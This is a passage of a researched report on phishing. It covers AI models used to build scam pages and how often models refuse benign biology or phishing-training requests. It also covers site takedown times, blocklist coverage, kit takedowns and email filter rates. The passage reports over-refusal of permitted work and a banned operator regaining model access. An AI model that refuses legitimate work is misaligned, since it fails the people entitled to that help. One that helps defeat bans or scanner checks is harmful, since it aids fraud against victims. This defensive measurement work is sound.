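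Attackers also go to considerable trouble to keep using the leading models. The virology platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban, although it already had a competitor's model to fall back on. Attackers wouldn't do this if every model were equally useful to them. But the operator may have valued Claude for its coding or scientific knowledge, neither of which matters much for writing a parcel notice.

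### The people refused by mistake

Models can refuse harmless requests from honest users. In an extreme example from *RefusalBench*, a 2026 test of biology questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was given 12 benign prompts five times each and refused 92% of the time. On the full set of prompts, which included riskier ones, Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Twelve prompts are too few to represent ordinary biology work, but a scientist who got those refusals could have quickly got an answer from another model, and so could someone with worse intentions.

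The same test suggests that refusals can depend heavily on how a question is presented. Amazon's Nova Pro refused under 1% of the prompts in their original form and 87% under another framing. If the model had been judging the danger of the questions, its refusal rate should have changed much less.

Refusing requests that openly mention phishing looks good in a test, but it may mostly block trainers and researchers. Many companies train employees by sending them imitation phishing emails, and the person who prepares these has no reason to hide their purpose. A criminal can ask for a delivery notice without mentioning phishing. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, but a company's training officer may not think of applying to it to write one email.

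People who are trying to avoid scams also paste them into chatbots. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, so the true ratio may be lower. Even so, a filter that reacted only to a scam's wording would turn away many potential victims asking for help.

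### Data that would settle the matter

Email providers have the phishing messages, and developers have recent records of what their models wrote. Comparing the two would give a first estimate of how much misuse a developer's monitoring catches. Suppose a provider confirms 1,000 phishing emails and a developer finds that its model wrote 200 of them. If the developer had already flagged the accounts behind 50 of those, its monitoring caught a quarter of the misuse that the model hadn't refused. The developer would need a separate count of the attackers it refused outright, because their emails wouldn't be in the sample. The comparison would have to happen before the developer deleted its records, and it would miss messages that the fraudster had rewritten.

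A website builder that hosts its customers' pages could make a similar estimate without outside help. For each reported phishing page, it could check whether its own model built the page, what the customer asked for and whether any safeguard reacted.

Measuring displacement requires data from several companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already tell other developers about some of the groups they ban, and those developers could publish how many reappear on their services and how soon. If one company tightened its filters on a known date and email providers saw no change in total phishing, the filters probably just moved the phishing elsewhere. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines wouldn't appear in the developers' figures, but police who seize a gang's computers could record which models were on them.

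Refusal tests also need to include honest requests. Researchers could pair each of Heiding and Lermen's 40 prompts with a legitimate one, such as a request for a real courier's notice or a security team's training email. They could then report how often a model helps the honest user and refuses the fraudster, and rerun the pairs with an agent that can see the page and the domain. If the extra context clearly improved the results, developers would have good reason to put their checks at the point where the agent publishes the page.

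## Are phishing sites removed before they do their damage?

If the fraudster manages to publish the Northway page, the host can still delete it and the registrar can suspend its domain. How much good this does depends on how many people have entered their card numbers by then. Researchers have mostly measured how long phishing sites stay up, because counting a site's victims is much harder.

In the spring of 2007, Moore and Clayton tried to measure both how quickly phishing sites were removed and how much damage they did first. They took reports from PhishTank, a public list that volunteers check, and tested each reported site twice an hour until it disappeared. The 1,707 ordinary phishing sites lasted an average of 58 hours after being reported, but half were gone within 20 hours.

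A few sites that survived for weeks raised the average lifetime. The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. If those logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median lifetime is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). The fitted values, μ = 3.01 and σ = 1.47, give a median of 20 hours and a mean of about 60.

### Twenty-five victims on the first day

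Moore and Clayton estimated that a phishing site collected about 25 real victims if it was removed within a day of being reported, and 10 more for each further day. They studied 20 sites on hacked servers whose visitor statistics anyone could read, and counted how many people each day reached the page that thanked them for their details. They then allowed for people who entered false details, because about half of the 414 submissions they could read from other phishing sites were obvious fakes.

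For a site that lasts *t* hours, where *t* is at least 24, that works out as:

*Victims* = 25 + 10 × (*t* − 24) ÷ 24

A phishing site that stays online for 58 hours collects about 39 victims. If the host removes it after 24 hours, it collects 25, or 36% fewer. Moore and Clayton's own figure for an average site is 33 victims, which would make the reduction 24%. So cutting the time online by more than half spares at most about a third of the victims, because most of them arrive on the first day.

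The formula also shows why old sites are still worth removing. The longest-lived ordinary site in the sample stayed up for more than six weeks. At 10 victims a day, a six-week site would collect 435, as many as 17 sites removed on the first day would collect together. This assumes that people keep visiting, and at least sometimes they did. A fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority drew responses steadily for a month and a half. Moore and Clayton concluded that removal reduces the damage even when it is slow.

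Twenty sites is a small sample for estimating a daily rate, and the number of responses varied a lot. One site, left out of the average because some of its data were missing, received more than 500 responses in a single day.

Much of the delay depended on who received the complaint. Phishing pages on Yahoo's free hosting lasted a median of 5 hours, compared with 31 hours on a Russian free host. Sites imitating the banks with the best removal record lasted about 12 hours on average, and those imitating the banks with the worst lasted more than four days, although some of this gap may reflect where the phishers chose to host them.

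### A gang that shared its machines

About half of the phishing reports that Moore and Clayton collected involved a single gang, known as rock-phish. Its domains stayed online for a mean of 94 hours and a median of 55.

An ordinary phisher at the time put a fake page on one hacked machine, and cleaning it up ended the attack. The rock-phish gang used hacked machines only to relay traffic to a central server, which held as many as 20 fake bank sites. Any machine could relay visitors for any of the gang's domains, so when an internet provider disconnected one, the domains switched to another and all the fake bank sites stayed online.

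The gang replaced machines about as fast as it lost them. The number of machines it added each day correlated at 0.74 with the number defenders removed, compared with only 0.37 for domains. Moore and Clayton's explanation is that the gang had probably automated replacing machines but still picked and paid for domains by hand.

In early 2007 the gang began using a newer method called fast-flux, which pointed each domain to five machines for a short time and then to another five. This made removing the machines almost pointless. Fast-flux domains lasted a median of 202 hours, more than eight days. Only a registrar could do much about them, and the gang made that harder by choosing meaningless names such as lof80.info. Because these names didn't imitate a bank's, a registrar had to rely on a stranger's word that the customer was a criminal.

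Defenders also worked separately. The number of domains registrars suspended on a given day had almost no relation to the number of machines internet providers disconnected. Moore and Clayton heard off the record that banks tended not to worry about the gang until its emails named them, even though the same machines served fake pages for their competitors.

In eight weeks, all of the gang's sites failed together only once, when the machines that translated its domain names into numeric addresses went down. The gang could easily replace one relay, but every site depended on those few machines.

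### When the victims arrive

Moore and Clayton started counting when somebody reported a site, so their figures can't measure the harm it had already done. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also covers the time before a report. Many phishing pages load a logo or other file from the real company's servers, or send victims to the real site afterward. In both cases, the victim's browser sends the company the phishing page's address. The researchers worked with a large financial services company that had logged this information, and used it to track visits to 404,628 phishing addresses in the year to September 2019.

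The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Detection came nearly nine hours after the first visit, when the site appeared in a shared feed of phishing addresses or in the company's own. By then, 63% of the victims had been to the page. Victims here are only those customers whose accounts somebody later broke into or used for a fraudulent transaction, not everyone who visited the page.

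Removing every page at the moment of detection would have spared only 37% of the victims. Hosts could not have protected the rest by working faster, because nobody had told them about the pages yet. Reports from people who forwarded suspicious emails to the company were also slow, with the first arriving an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign's first message.

Browser warnings took effect soon after detection. In browsers that had them, attacks were 72% as effective after one hour as before detection, 44% after two hours, and at most 10% from the seventh hour on. Takedown still helps people whose browsers give no warning. Samsung's browser, which had no warnings as far as the researchers knew, accounted for 8% of visits by the company's known customers. Takedown also helps people who open an old email days later. A day after detection, visits to phishing pages were again growing faster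 than the number of emails sent.

These averages include a few very large campaigns. The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the visits from known customers. The biggest ran on one hacked website for 259 days and received more than 145,000 of those visits. When Oest and colleagues reported pages from campaigns like this, the attackers had often moved to another address on the same server by the time blocklists added the original. A takedown team could therefore report good numbers by closing hundreds of small sites and still miss most of the victims.

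The company could also protect people after they had entered their passwords. On average, 5.2 days passed between a customer's visit to a phishing page and a fraudulent transaction. The company could match many of the visits to accounts, which let it secure tens of thousands of those accounts.

The study covers a single brand, and only the 39% of known phishing sites imitating it that loaded something from the company or sent visitors back to it. A financial company with its own phishing team probably learns of fakes sooner than a courier like Northway would, so the share of victims who arrive before detection could be higher for smaller brands.

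### Half gone in five and a half hours

The most detailed recent measurements come from Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*. They took 286,237 phishing addresses from the APWG's feed over five months and had an automated browser open each one every 30 minutes. If a page failed to load three times in a row, they treated it as gone.

The median page lasted 5.46 hours after the feed listed it, and the mean was 54 hours. Compared with 2007, the median had fallen by almost three quarters, while the mean had barely changed. Both studies measure a site's lifetime from when it appears in a shared feed, though the feeds differ. It looks as if the typical page now disappears much sooner, while long-lived pages remain as much of a problem as before.

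Pages imitating delivery companies came down fastest. Half of the fake pages for the US Postal Service, DHL and the British courier Evri were down in under two hours. But the average for Evri pages was 74 hours, the longest among the ten brands the researchers list. A fake Northway page would probably come down the same afternoon, with a small chance of staying up for weeks.

The crawler recorded that a page had disappeared but not who removed it. Lee and colleagues suggest that fraudsters who imitate delivery companies favour fast, aggressive campaigns. If so, they may abandon many pages themselves. In 2007 the rock-phish gang was already buying new domains while its old ones still worked. If phishers expect to use each page only briefly, it is less surprising that *INFERMAL* found almost no sign that they prefer registrars that suspend domains slowly.

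The way a page fails gives some clues about why it is offline. Of the 90,356 domains examined from attacks on the ten brands, 67% no longer resolved, meaning that DNS returned no address for them. For another 27%, the server answered but the page was missing, and for 5% the connection timed out.

Registrars shouldn't be credited with the whole 67%, because an attacker can delete a domain's DNS records and a hosting platform can withdraw a customer's subdomain. The researchers classed nearly 27,000 of the 61,000 domains that stopped resolving as using a web-hosting service such as Wix. Similarly, either the host or the phisher could have deleted the missing pages.

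Some of the pages recorded as missing may still have been online, because many phishing kits show security companies a false error. Oest and colleagues found several kits that displayed a fake notice saying the domain had been suspended. Lee and colleagues disguised their crawler, but a kit that recognised it could have made a site look offline while victims were still using it. Lee and colleagues also found that 3.2% of sites came back after failing three checks. Both problems would make the true lifetimes longer than the published ones.

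A bigger gap is the time between a page's first victims and its listing, which is when the measurement starts. Lee and colleagues call this period minimal and cite Oest and colleagues in support, but Oest and colleagues found that it lasted nearly nine hours and included most of the victims. If both studies' figures applied to the same attack, the page would disappear about 14 hours after its first victim, and well over 63% of the victims would have visited by then.

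Phishing sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, against 1.9 hours for those that changed once. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that changing a page's appearance helps it escape detection. That may be true, but their crawler took a screenshot only every half hour, so a site had to survive about 50 hours before it could record 100 changes. Long-lived sites would therefore show more changes even if the changes didn't protect them.

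### How many pages Google listed in time

Lee and colleagues also checked the addresses against Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, and found 18.4% of them on it. Of the seven other blocklists they tried, OpenPhish listed the most, at less than 6%.

The figure is low partly because many pages exist so briefly. The addresses that Google never listed had a median lifetime of 2.7 hours, compared with 7.9 for those it did list. This comparison is rough, because the mean lifetimes for the two groups, 36 and 56 hours, can't be combined to give the overall mean of 54. According to the researchers, Google is not a member of the APWG, so it had to find the pages by other means, and some would have disappeared before it could check them. If Google tends to list the pages that attract the most visitors, its list protects a larger share of people than the 18.4% of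 addresses it covers.

The paper claims that 84% of phishing sites are down before Google detects them. This figure is the share of sites (83.93%) that didn't last as long as Google's mean detection time of 108.7 hours, although the abstract reads as though the researchers had compared each site's removal with its own listing.

The mean is misleading here because a few very late listings can raise it sharply. Suppose ten phishing sites each last 24 hours, and Google lists nine of them after one hour and the tenth after 1,000 hours. The mean detection time is about 101 hours. None of the sites lasted that long, so this method would count all ten as gone before detection, even though users had a warning for nine of them within an hour.

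The real data are lopsided in the same way. Google's median detection time was only 5.8 hours, and the sites it listed had a median lifetime of 7.9 hours, so many were probably still up when their warnings appeared. A site-by-site count could be far below 84%, but the published medians aren't enough to calculate it.

### One page with several lifetimes

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. The study followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months and reported that they stayed accessible for an average of 11.5 days after detection. The average was 23 days for domains that misspelled or altered a brand's name.

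Lim and colleagues tracked phishing domains rather than individual pages. They noted when each domain last appeared in a zone file, the list a registry publishes of active domains under an ending such as .com. A host can delete a phishing page in an hour while its domain stays in the zone file for weeks. The researchers also classed about a third of their domains as legitimate ones that attackers had broken into, which a registrar has good reason to leave alone.

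Takedown companies sometimes advertise removal in minutes, and that can also be true. Suppose the fraudster registers the Northway domain a week in advance, then sends the first messages at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and the first victims arrive at the same time. A feed lists the page at 6 p.m. A takedown company contacts the host at 8 p.m., and the host deletes the page 15 minutes later. The registrar suspends the domain at 6 a.m. on the Saturday of the following week.

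| Who measures | Clock starts | Clock stops | Published result | The Northway page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takedown company (one possible method) | Request to the host | Page gone | Minutes | 15 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues | Listing in the APWG's feed | Three failed checks in a row | Median 5.5 hours, mean 54 hours | 2¼ hours |
| Moore and Clayton | Report to PhishTank | Page gone or changed | Median 20 hours, mean 58 hours | 2¼ hours |
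| Oest and colleagues | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | Mean 21 hours | About 11 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Listing in a feed | Domain leaves the zone file | Mean 11.5 days | 11½ days |

These lifetimes all describe the same fraud. The takedown company's 15 minutes fairly measures how quickly the host responds, but the page had been collecting card numbers for 11 hours when the company sent its request. If the company had waited until the next day, its figure would still be 15 minutes.

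Suspending the domain (the last row) also stops the fraudster from putting up another page on a new host and reusing links that are already in people's inboxes. But by the time this happens, a blocklist may have made the domain nearly worthless, and a new one costs a few dollars.

Potential victims are at risk from the first message until a host deletes the phishing page or a browser blocks it. Finding the page at 10 a.m. instead of 6 p.m. would shorten that period far more than cutting the host's response time from an hour to a minute.

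### Shutting down the supplier

Investigators can also target the business that supplies the pages. In June 2026 they targeted Outsider Enterprise, which sold a phishing kit for $88 a week (James, 2026, *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*). Google's complaint against the sellers alleged that they taught customers to generate scam pages with its AI model, Gemini. Deleting a page does little to hinder a customer who can replace it so easily.

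The FBI disrupted an AI-powered phishing service that used over a million URLs (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*). It linked the service to about 3.87 million stolen cards and an estimated $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023, according to Expert Insights' *Google And FBI Disrupt China-Based Phishing Service Behind A Million Scam URLs*. Those losses average roughly $54 million a month, so even a brief interruption of the service could prevent more harm than removing a great many pages, provided its customers could not switch to another service.

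Google filed its lawsuit on 12 June, and the FBI announced its part, Operation Ghost Hook, the next day. CyberScoop reports that the FBI took control of thousands of domains registered through US companies and the domains behind the group's main administration servers. It also seized an online shop on Shopify and about $100,000 held in the group's wallets, and used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to get information about customers. Visitors to the seized domains now see an FBI notice, which is clearer than a dead link for anyone who clicks on an old message.

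This approach resembles the failure of the rock-phish gang's name servers. Thousands of pages depended on a few servers, so losing the servers should have disrupted the phishing more than losing the pages. But customers with their own domains outside the United States could continue if their copies of the kit still worked.

The Outsider phishing kit evidently stayed in use after a takedown. Group-IB, a security company, found more than 700 new pages within a month of the disruption, according to its 3 September study, which is summarised in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026). But the article elsewhere describes the 700 as domains, and how well the takedown worked depends heavily on which is right.

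Before the operation, Group-IB had counted more than 100,000 phishing pages between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 17,000 a month. If the 700 are pages, output fell by about 96%. Group-IB had also linked more than 10,000 domains to the kit. If those came from the same six months, the monthly average was about 1,700, and 700 new domains would be a fall of only 58%. Neither figure suggests that the operation failed, at least in the first month, but a 58% fall would leave the service at about two fifths of its old size, rather than nearly wiped out.

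Group-IB's count could also miss some phishing pages. The kit names its files in a fixed pattern, with a prefix for each stage of the fraud, and a seller who knew investigators were looking for that pattern could change it. Customers may also have switched to other kits, whose pages wouldn't appear in a count of Outsider's, so total phishing could have stayed the same while Outsider's share fell sharply.

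While the pattern lasts, it also helps with ordinary takedown. Mascellino reports that Group-IB recommends tracking new pages by their file names and using matches to trigger removal. A defender who searches for these names doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain, which could shorten the time before detection, when most of the harm occurs.

The $100,000 the FBI seized probably wasn't much of a setback. Group-IB says more than 230 members of the kit's main Telegram group had bought it. If 230 customers each paid $88 a week, the sellers would have taken in about $20,000 a week and made $100,000 in about five weeks. Losing the group may have hurt more. It had over 5,000 subscribers, and the operator, who goes by ChenLun, has since deleted it. A new service would have to find those customers again and persuade them that the FBI wasn't reading their messages.

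Arresting a phishing kit's developers may reduce phishing for longer than seizing its servers, because a kit needs somebody to maintain it. On 22 September, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that they had taken down EvilTokens, a do-it-yourself kit sold on Telegram for breaking into Outlook email accounts. Its targets included banks, estate agents and healthcare providers, according to Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*. Police can keep an arrested developer from opening a new Telegram channel the following week, but a partner with a copy of the code could still open one. It would take a count like Group-IB's, repeated over several months, to show whether the arrests reduced phishing for longer than the seizure of Outsider's servers did.

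Other suppliers were still operating on a large scale. *Microsoft and partners disrupt vast Chinese-language phishing kit ecosystem* (Kapko, 2026) reports that on 14 October Microsoft and its partners moved against a group of Chinese-language phishing kits. Criminals had used the kits to send more than a billion messages to over 75,000 organisations in less than ten months. Microsoft had counted 8.3 billion phishing threats in the first quarter of the year. At that rate, and if the two counts are comparable, the kits produced about 4% of the total, so closing them permanently would leave most phishing in place.

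## How much do email filters and blocklists catch?

Because so much phishing stays up, people still depend on their email provider's filter and their browser's blocklist. Published figures for how much these catch range from about 15% to more than 99.9%. Both can be accurate, because the low figure is a share of newly found scam websites and the high one is a share of all junk mail, most of which is easy to recognise.

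### Four thousand new scam sites

*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes a small AI system that investigates a website much as a fraud analyst would. It opens the pages, fills in forms with invented details and searches elsewhere for the company behind the site. One site offered a free backpack in the name of an American sports retailer. The system completed the survey, played the game that chose the "winner" and reached a page asking for a credit card. It also detected that the countdown restarted after reaching zero.

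The researchers ran ReDence for 28 days in October 2026 on a public feed of newly issued website certificates. The feed supplied 21.7 million domains, of which 552,809 had a website that loaded. ReDence flagged 4,054 of these, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams.

They immediately checked each scam against Google Safe Browsing (with Chrome's stronger "Enhanced" setting turned on), Microsoft Edge's SmartScreen, and browser add-ons from Malwarebytes and Norton. They also reported every site to all four companies and to its host, and kept checking for a week.

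| | When found | Within seven days | Credential phishing, when found | Other scams, when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |
| At least one of the four | 27.5% | – | 61.2% | 17.4% |
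| Site unavailable | 17.7% | 41.3% | 34.8% | 12.6% |

The combined catch rate of 27.5% overstates the protection most people have, because few people run four protections at once. Chrome with no add-ons caught 16.3% of the sites, close to the 18.4% that Lee and colleagues found for Google in a different sample. The four protections also tended to catch the same sites. If each had caught sites independently of the others, together they would have caught about 52%.

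Some free blocklists overlap far less. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three lists that DNS resolvers can use and found only 665 domains on all three, although two of the lists shared more than 55,000. In a week of lookups from an American research and education network, one list would have blocked 2,907 of the names looked up, another 236 and the third 27, with very little overlap. The lists' curators disagree about what counts as a threat, so adding a second list may help a lot, but it may also block sites that the first list's curator deliberately left off.

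The widest gap in the October results is between credential phishing, which tries to collect login details, and everything else, such as fake shops, loans and job offers. Software can fairly easily recognise a copy of a bank's login page on the wrong domain, but a fake shop looks like a real one until the goods fail to arrive. Google had listed 44% of the sites impersonating banks and card companies when ReDence found them, and 70% within a week. For home-improvement scams, the figures were 5% and 12%. Google's median time to list a site was about 30 hours for the fake banks and four days for the fake shops.

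The Northway page copies a brand but asks for a card number, so it shares a feature with both groups. Whether a blocklist catches it probably depends on whether the blocklist's software has data on what Northway's real website looks like.

### How much the reports helped

Google's coverage doubled in the week after Kaur and colleagues reported the sites. They don't attribute the whole rise to their reports, because blocklists constantly find new scams on their own. *PhishLang* (2024) found a similar rise with an earlier detection system. Google's coverage of one kind of evasive page went from 35% to at least 70% after reports.

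Google's rise of 16.7 percentage points amounts to about 675 sites, and Google confirmed that the reports had helped it identify 83 of them, or 12%. The shares for the other three companies are 11% to 13%. These shares are minimums because a company may use a report without saying so, and the real contribution could be much larger.

Reports seem to have helped more with getting sites taken down. About 950 more sites became unavailable during the week, and hosting providers confirmed that the reports had helped get 583 removed. But only 26 of the 71 providers gave such confirmation. Another 18 acknowledged the report without saying what they did, and 27 never replied. Some of the sites may also have closed because their owners had finished with them.

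### What the October sample favours

A feed of new certificates over-represents new domains, which often appear in it before any victim has visited them. No one is harmed when a blocklist hasn't yet listed a site with no visitors, so the first column of the table understates how well people were protected.

The feed also under-represents free hosting, because a hosting platform can cover all its customers' subdomains with one certificate. In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) collected 33,387 observations of phishing pages from two operational feeds between April and August, and 45% were on free hosting. A legitimate website that has been hacked usually has a certificate already, so it would appear in the feed only when that certificate was renewed.

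ReDence missed some scams too. The researchers checked 2,000 of the sites it passed as harmless and found one scam, which suggests about 270 in the whole set. Because this estimate is based on a single case, the true number could be from a few to about 1,500. In an earlier test, ReDence missed job scams that asked for money only after moving the applicant to WhatsApp or Telegram. Blocklists probably have trouble detecting those too, so their coverage of all scams could be lower than the table shows.

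If browsers adopted a tool like ReDence, its mistakes would fall on people such as new shopkeepers, because it treated a short business history and a lack of reviews as suspicious. ReDence ran on two workstations and was wrong about only 12 of the sites it flagged in October. In the earlier test, though, it wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 honest sites, and at that rate it would have flagged about 17,000 honest sites in October. The researchers had chosen real shops and lenders for that test because they resembled the scams, and most new websites presumably look nothing like shops or lenders.

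### Planting pages to time the blocklists

Researchers could measure how much reporting scams helps by reporting only half of those they find, but that would leave people exposed to the rest. A group that included PayPal staff avoided this problem by building its own harmless phishing pages.

For *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues put 2,380 imitation PayPal pages online and reported them to ten anti-phishing organisations. Some pages were open to every visitor, while others hid from the automated scanners that blocklists use, as many criminal phishing kits do. *Wild Wild Phish*, a later talk by co-author Doupé, reports that browsers blocked 49.4% of the open pages, after an average of 126 minutes, and 23.0% of the hidden ones, after an average of 238 minutes.

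Hiding works because a blocklist operator can't take every report on trust, or anyone could get a competitor's website blocked. The operator checks the page with a scanner, and if the scanner receives an error message or something harmless, the report appears mistaken and the operator ignores it. The page stays off the list until a later scanner or a person is served the version that victims see.

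The follow-up study, *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), used 2,862 new pages over nine months of 2019. By then, Google's list covered 92.9% of the open pages on desktop computers, typically within an hour. When visitors first passed through a link-shortening service, listing took nearly three hours and coverage fell to 86.1%. The researchers estimate that a delay of that length can produce up to 20% more victims. Google listed none of the pages that hid their content until the visitor interacted with them.

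Phones had much weaker protection. Chrome and Safari on phones blocked 57.8% of the open pages and none of the pages that appeared only on phones. Google's list included those pages, but the warnings appeared only on computers, where the pages wouldn't open. These results are seven years old, and the blocklist operators fixed several of the faults the researchers reported. But Kaur and colleagues tested desktop browsers, so their results don't show how well phone browsers block these pages now, and most people would open the Northway link on a phone.

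The experiments also showed how much a blocklist depends on other organisations. Google's coverage of the open pages fell from 100% in July 2019 to 64.8% in September. The most likely cause was a fault in PayPal's own scanning system, which had stopped visiting most of the pages people reported to it. PayPal fixed the fault, and coverage recovered in October.

The planted pages also let the researchers compare ways of reporting. When they sent Google only the addresses of some hidden pages, it listed 20.4% of them. When they used a tool that attached evidence such as a screenshot, it listed 90.7%, although the median listing took ten hours. Twelve hosting providers said the evidence in ReDence's reports, which record what the system did on each site and what it found, helped them check a case faster. Attaching evidence takes very little effort, so it may be the easiest improvement available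 to blocklists and hosts.

Google's figures of 92.9% in 2019 and 16.3% in October 2026 aren't comparable, so they don't show that its blocklist has got worse. The 2019 researchers reported their planted pages immediately and counted any that Google listed within a week, and every page imitated one of the brands that phishers copy most. The fairest comparison in the October data is with the fake banks, 70% of which were listed a week after being reported, and some of those banks were probably hiding from scanners.

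### When a scanner can't see the page

Almost all phishing pages may now hide from automated scanners, at least in one set of Japanese data. *PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) examined 6,020 phishing addresses that analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team had confirmed between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanning services had failed to retrieve the phishing content for 77% of them. The failure rate rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024 and 100% in early 2025. Some pages may have been offline when they were scanned, so these figures are an upper limit on deliberate hiding. The rise is consistent with a report by Mitchell, of the security company OPSWAT, that Microsoft's count of phishing pages behind CAPTCHA tests more than doubled between February and March 2026.

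When PhishLumos can't read a page, it investigates what surrounds the page. A group of AI agents checks which other domains share the server, certificate or registration pattern, then writes a rule to identify the rest of the phishing campaign. In the median case, it found every known address in a campaign eight days before the Japanese analysts had confirmed them. Each starting address cost about 23 cents and took a minute to process. The eight-day lead is only over the analysts, so some pages could already have had victims when PhishLumos found them.

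Google has also put a language model in Chrome as part of the Enhanced setting, which it describes as twice as safe as the standard one (Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams*). Malicious pages should be harder to hide from a model on the user's computer, because the victim has to see them. Kaur and colleagues measured 16.3% with the Enhanced setting on, though their automated browser may not have triggered every check that a person's would.

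### What "99.9% blocked" leaves in the inbox

Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Google repeats both numbers on another page about scams, so they look more like a claim it reuses than figures it measures regularly.

If the 15 billion messages blocked each day are 99.9% of unwanted mail, the other 0.1% is about 15 million a day, or about 5.5 billion a year. These are upper limits, because Google claims to block "more than" 99.9%.

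The percentage is even less informative about phishing, because phishing makes up so little of unwanted mail. *Effectively Monitoring the Health of the Anti-phishing Ecosystem* (Geer and Oest, 2021) reports that Google was detecting more than 100 million phishing emails a day in early 2020. If the number is still about 100 million, Gmail could stop 99.9% of unwanted mail and still deliver 15% of all phishing, provided it stopped all other unwanted mail.

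Emails tailored to one person hardly affect the total at all. In this example, the volumes of bulk mail and ordinary phishing roughly follow Google's figures, and the rest is invented:

| Kind of email | Sent per day | Share stopped | Delivered per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam and malware | 14.9 billion | 99.99% | 1,490,000 |
| Ordinary phishing | 100 million | 90% | 10,000,000 |
| Tailored phishing | 150,000 | 50% | 75,000 |
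| All unwanted mail | 15 billion | 99.92% | 11,565,000 |

If a filter missed half of the tailored emails, its vendor could still advertise a 99.9% catch rate. If it missed all of them, the overall rate would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Microsoft publishes a miss rate for malicious email alone. Redmond Magazine's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025) puts it at 0.003% and says that the filter wrongly blocks 0.001% of clean mail. If that miss rate applied to the 8.3 billion phishing threats Microsoft counted in the first quarter of 2026, the filter would have missed about 250,000 emails that quarter, or about a million a year at that pace.

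Proofpoint, which sells a competing filter, reports that Microsoft's filter misses 408 advanced threats a year for every 1,000 users, or about eight a week. At that rate, 2.5 million users would account for all of the million misses, and Microsoft's filter almost certainly protects far more people. At least one of the two figures must cover less than it seems to.

Microsoft and Proofpoint both evaluated their own filters. Microsoft can count a missed email only after a person or a later scan recognises it as malicious. Proofpoint counted only threats that its own filter had caught. In 696 assessments for customers, it found that a median of 27.1% of those threats had got past Microsoft, but this method leaves out threats that Microsoft caught and Proofpoint missed. Microsoft (2026) ran its own comparison with competing filters and found that it missed the fewest serious threats. An outside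 group could compare the filters independently by sending harmless phishing emails to accounts protected by each one, as PhishFarm did with web pages.

Datta, in *Microsoft Defender removes 70 per cent of malicious emails*, reports that Microsoft's filter removes 70% of malicious emails after delivery. The 70% is probably Microsoft's share of all the malicious mail removed after delivery, because Microsoft describes its filter as doing most of that removal even where a customer has added another company's product. It can't mean that 70% of malicious mail reaches the inbox first, if the miss rate is anywhere near 0.003%. Removal can also be slow enough for many people to open the email first. Proofpoint gives a median of 41.7 minutes for Microsoft to detect a threat that Proofpoint had already blocked.

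Raw totals also don't show what share of phishing emails filters catch. Microsoft's count of phishing emails fell to 7.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*), but that could be because attackers sent fewer or because the filter recognised fewer.

### Emails that give a filter little to read

Some emails contain much less evidence for a filter to use than others. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails that people reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group between June 2025 and June 2026. In 73% of them, the attacker wanted the recipient to follow a link.

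Fake invoices have moved furthest away from links. The share that asked the recipient to make contact some other way, such as by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025, when it exceeded the share that asked for a click. Attackers often put the whole story in an attached PDF and write very little in the email, so a filter that checks only the message text has almost nothing to analyze. Some also send a calendar invitation that repeats the phone number, which the recipient's calendar then shows again in a reminder.

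Only about 5% of the emails had PDFs attached, so this is still a small part of the problem. But the collection contains reported emails, so we can't tell from it how many similar ones people believed.

### What the bulk-sender rules changed

Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to authenticate them, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below a set level. Yahoo introduced its own requirements alongside Google's. Google became stricter in November 2025 and now rejects some mail that doesn't comply, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

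The rules clearly changed how companies send email. Valimail, which sells email authentication, reports Google's results in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*: Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

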